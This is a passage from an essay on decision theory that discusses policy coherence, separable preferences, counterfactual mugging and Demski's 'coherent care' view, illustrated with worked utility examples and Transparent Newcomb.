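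He also describes a kind of actual preference that doesn't depend on Nesov's story about bans. An agent can make a conditional choice, such as "If I choose either A or B, it will be A," while every option remains available. The agent doesn't have to imagine learning that the others have been banned. Many such choices could conflict, so we could test them for coherence. But an agent that has already selected its policy doesn't need to make any of them.

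### One policy as several choices

A policy already contains instructions for different situations, so we may not need other menus. Suppose again that the walker's utility is 1 for the very comfortable stroll, 0 for the miserable one and u for the comfortable stroll with the umbrella. With the probabilities in the original table, each forecast contributes one term to a policy's expected utility:

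| | Take the umbrella | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| "Sunny" | 0.6u | 0.5 |
| "Rainy" | 0.4u | 0.1 |

As we saw, if she maximises expected utility, her policy must do as well as possible on each term. So if she chooses to follow the forecast, two inequalities must hold:

- On "sunny", 0.5 ≥ 0.6u, so u is at most 5/6.
- On "rainy", 0.4u ≥ 0.1, so u is at least 1/4.

These are the two ends of the range we found earlier. Each inequality is like her answer to a separate standard gamble, although she made only one decision.

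The parts of a policy can also contradict each other. If she took the umbrella only on a "sunny" forecast, u would have to be at least 5/6 and at most 1/4, so no walker with these utilities for the best and worst strolls could have chosen that policy.

With more possible observations, we can learn more from one policy. Suppose the forecast gives a chance of rain of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The walker trusts it and thinks all ten forecasts are possible, so she can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. If she decides to take the umbrella only when the chance of rain is 25% or more, then u must be between 0.75 and 0.85. Only 11 of the 1,024 policies fit some value of u: always taking the umbrella, never taking it, or taking it at or above one of nine cutoffs. No value of u fits a policy of taking it at 15% but leaving it at 25%.

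This seems to answer Nesov's claim that a single decision has nothing to be coherent with. The walker chooses her policy once, but most of the policies she could choose would fail the test. However, the test assumes that what she does on one forecast doesn't affect the value of what she does on another, because we added up the terms for the different forecasts. It also assumes that her utilities stay the same whatever the forecast. If she could care more about the umbrella after some forecasts than after others, all 1,024 policies would pass.

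### Branches that we can't value separately

Adding up the branches fails for the mother who wants to be fair to Abbie and Ben. Suppose she tosses a coin and has to choose a policy for giving out one treat:

| If heads | If tails | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbie | Abbie | No |
| Ben | Ben | No |
| Abbie | Ben | Yes |
| Ben | Abbie | Yes |

She is indifferent between the two fair policies and prefers both of them to the others. To see why no sum fits her ranking, we can compare policies that differ only on tails:

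1. She prefers "Abbie on heads, Ben on tails" to "Abbie both times". If each branch had its own value, giving the treat to Ben would have to be better on tails.
2. She prefers "Ben on heads, Abbie on tails" to "Ben both times". So giving it to Abbie would have to be better on tails.

What she wants on tails depends on what she does on heads, so her preferences aren't what economists call *separable* across branches. The couple deciding between three cities don't have separable preferences either, because their choice of fallback depends on what would have happened if the job offer had come.

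If an observer treated the mother's policy of "Abbie on heads, Ben on tails" as two choices, he would draw the wrong conclusion. He might think she wanted Abbie to have the treat on heads and Ben to have it on tails, when she would have been just as happy with the reverse. A mother who did have those preferences would choose the same policy, so he couldn't tell from the policy alone which preferences she had. To find out whether her preferences are separable, he would need to know how she ranks some of the policies she didn't choose.

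The situation can also make branches depend on each other, as in counterfactual mugging. If we looked only at the tails branch, we would conclude that an agent who pays prefers losing $100 to keeping it, even if she cares only about money.

Dai and Nesov discussed this problem in June 2009. Nesov wondered whether it makes sense to assign a probability to an ordinary observation, since an agent choosing among strategies considers every possible observation together. Dai replied that, leaving aside cases like counterfactual mugging, we can assign one if the agent's preferences over strategies meet certain conditions, mainly that its preferences about each branch are independent of the others, as in his August post.

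Dai's condition specifies when we can treat the parts of a policy as separate choices. But whether it holds depends on how the agent ranks all her policies, and the policy she picks doesn't reveal that ranking. So if we use separability to find many choices in one policy, we are relying on information about policies she didn't choose.

Nesov thought simple computer programs could easily be used to break Dai's condition. One program can sometimes prove what another would do and act on the result, which links branches that would otherwise be separate.

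### Decisions with a shared purpose

Demski's essay *coherent care* suggests another way to count an agent's decisions. He defines a *decision-point* as an agent's state of mind at some moment together with the actions available to it, and a *decision procedure* as a rule that gives an action for every decision-point. A *decision problem* takes a decision procedure and determines what happens to an agent that uses it. The outcome may depend on the procedure's actions at several decision-points, some of which may be situations that a predictor only imagines.

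Some philosophers think updateless and ordinary theories don't conflict, because updateless theories evaluate policies and ordinary theories evaluate actions. Demski rejects this view because he thinks an agent is, at its core, many related decisions with a common purpose. He compares an agent to an animal, whose parts generally don't work against each other. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks good advice likewise shouldn't set an agent's decisions against each other.

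This means coherence can apply to an updateless agent, since a policy it selects once may still cover several decision-points. The earlier test, that no other policy is better for some decision-points and worse for none, is called Pareto-optimality.

We can apply this test to the version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result:

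| Policy | Gain on heads | Gain on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |

Suppose the agent at each decision-point knows how the coin landed and cares only about its gain on that result. "Never pay" fails the test, because "always pay" gains more on both heads and tails. The other three policies pass. In the original game, the agent decides only on tails, so if we count only that decision-point, refusing passes and paying fails.

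The test works even though the branches are linked, because it doesn't require adding up separate values for what the agent does on each branch. But it leads back to something like expected utility. By the reasoning behind Wald's theorem, a policy that passes when also compared with mixtures maximises some weighted sum of the utilities at the decision-points, where the weights play the role of probabilities. Demski says that Pareto-optimality isn't the only way to define a shared purpose.

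Demski's position also supports Nesov's view that what an agent would do after an impossible ban tells us little about whether it is rational. Demski calls a decision problem *calibrated* for an agent if the agent's expectations match what happens when it faces the problem. A problem with a surprise ban is not calibrated for an agent that was certain it would have every policy available. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent false beliefs and then criticise its choice, though he allows that sometimes the decision procedure causes the mismatch.

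### Uncertainty about what to care about

The agent's values may also differ between decision-points. To handle this, Demski returns to the idea behind *Geometric UDT*, this time dividing the possible worlds into groups. He treats the division as the agent's moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what to care about. A policy is acceptable only if no other policy does better in one group without doing worse in another.

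If all the worlds belong to one group, the agent has no moral uncertainty and can average over all of them, as an ordinary updateless agent does. If heads and tails belong to different groups, the agent may refuse to pay in the original game. Demski now gives it a reason to refuse, which is that it cares about getting utility in the real world, and how the coin landed is part of what it needed to know to decide what to care about.

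On this account, decisions can share a purpose without sharing the same utility function. Suppose an agent becomes more confident on one branch that animals matter morally, and less confident on another. It may spend more on animals on the first branch than on the second, as if its utility function had changed. The two decisions still share a purpose because they respond to the same uncertainty about what matters. So an observer who finds that no single set of values for money and animals fits both branches can't conclude that the agent is incoherent.

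Demski suggests that an agent whose moral uncertainty is fine-grained enough should act entirely on its updated beliefs. The game in the last table is a problem for this suggestion. Even if heads and tails are in separate groups, "always pay" does better than "never pay" in both. An agent that updates on the coin and considers only what its payment can cause never pays, so it violates the requirement Demski started with. He says the proposal isn't fully worked out and he is unsure of the details.

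Readers of the essay have mostly questioned its examples. In one, Transparent Newcomb, an agent can see inside two boxes and finds the large one empty. The small box contains some money, and Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one. Demski argues that the best policy is to leave the small box even when the large one is empty, because Omega fills the large box for agents with that policy, so they never see it empty.

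One commenter doubted that the problem makes sense, because some of the agent's supposed options are inconsistent with a perfect predictor. Another argued that Omega might check only what the agent would do on seeing a *full* large box. In that case, an agent who finds the large box empty should take the small box.

Demski notes that the problem has many variants, which affect what we can infer from the agent's policy. If Omega checks what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, the agent gets the larger prize by having a policy of leaving the small box in that case, so this part of the policy is evidence about what it wants. If Omega checks only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, an agent that would leave the small box then will never see the large one empty. Its policy for an empty box has no effect on what it gets, so we can't infer anything about its utilities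 from that part.
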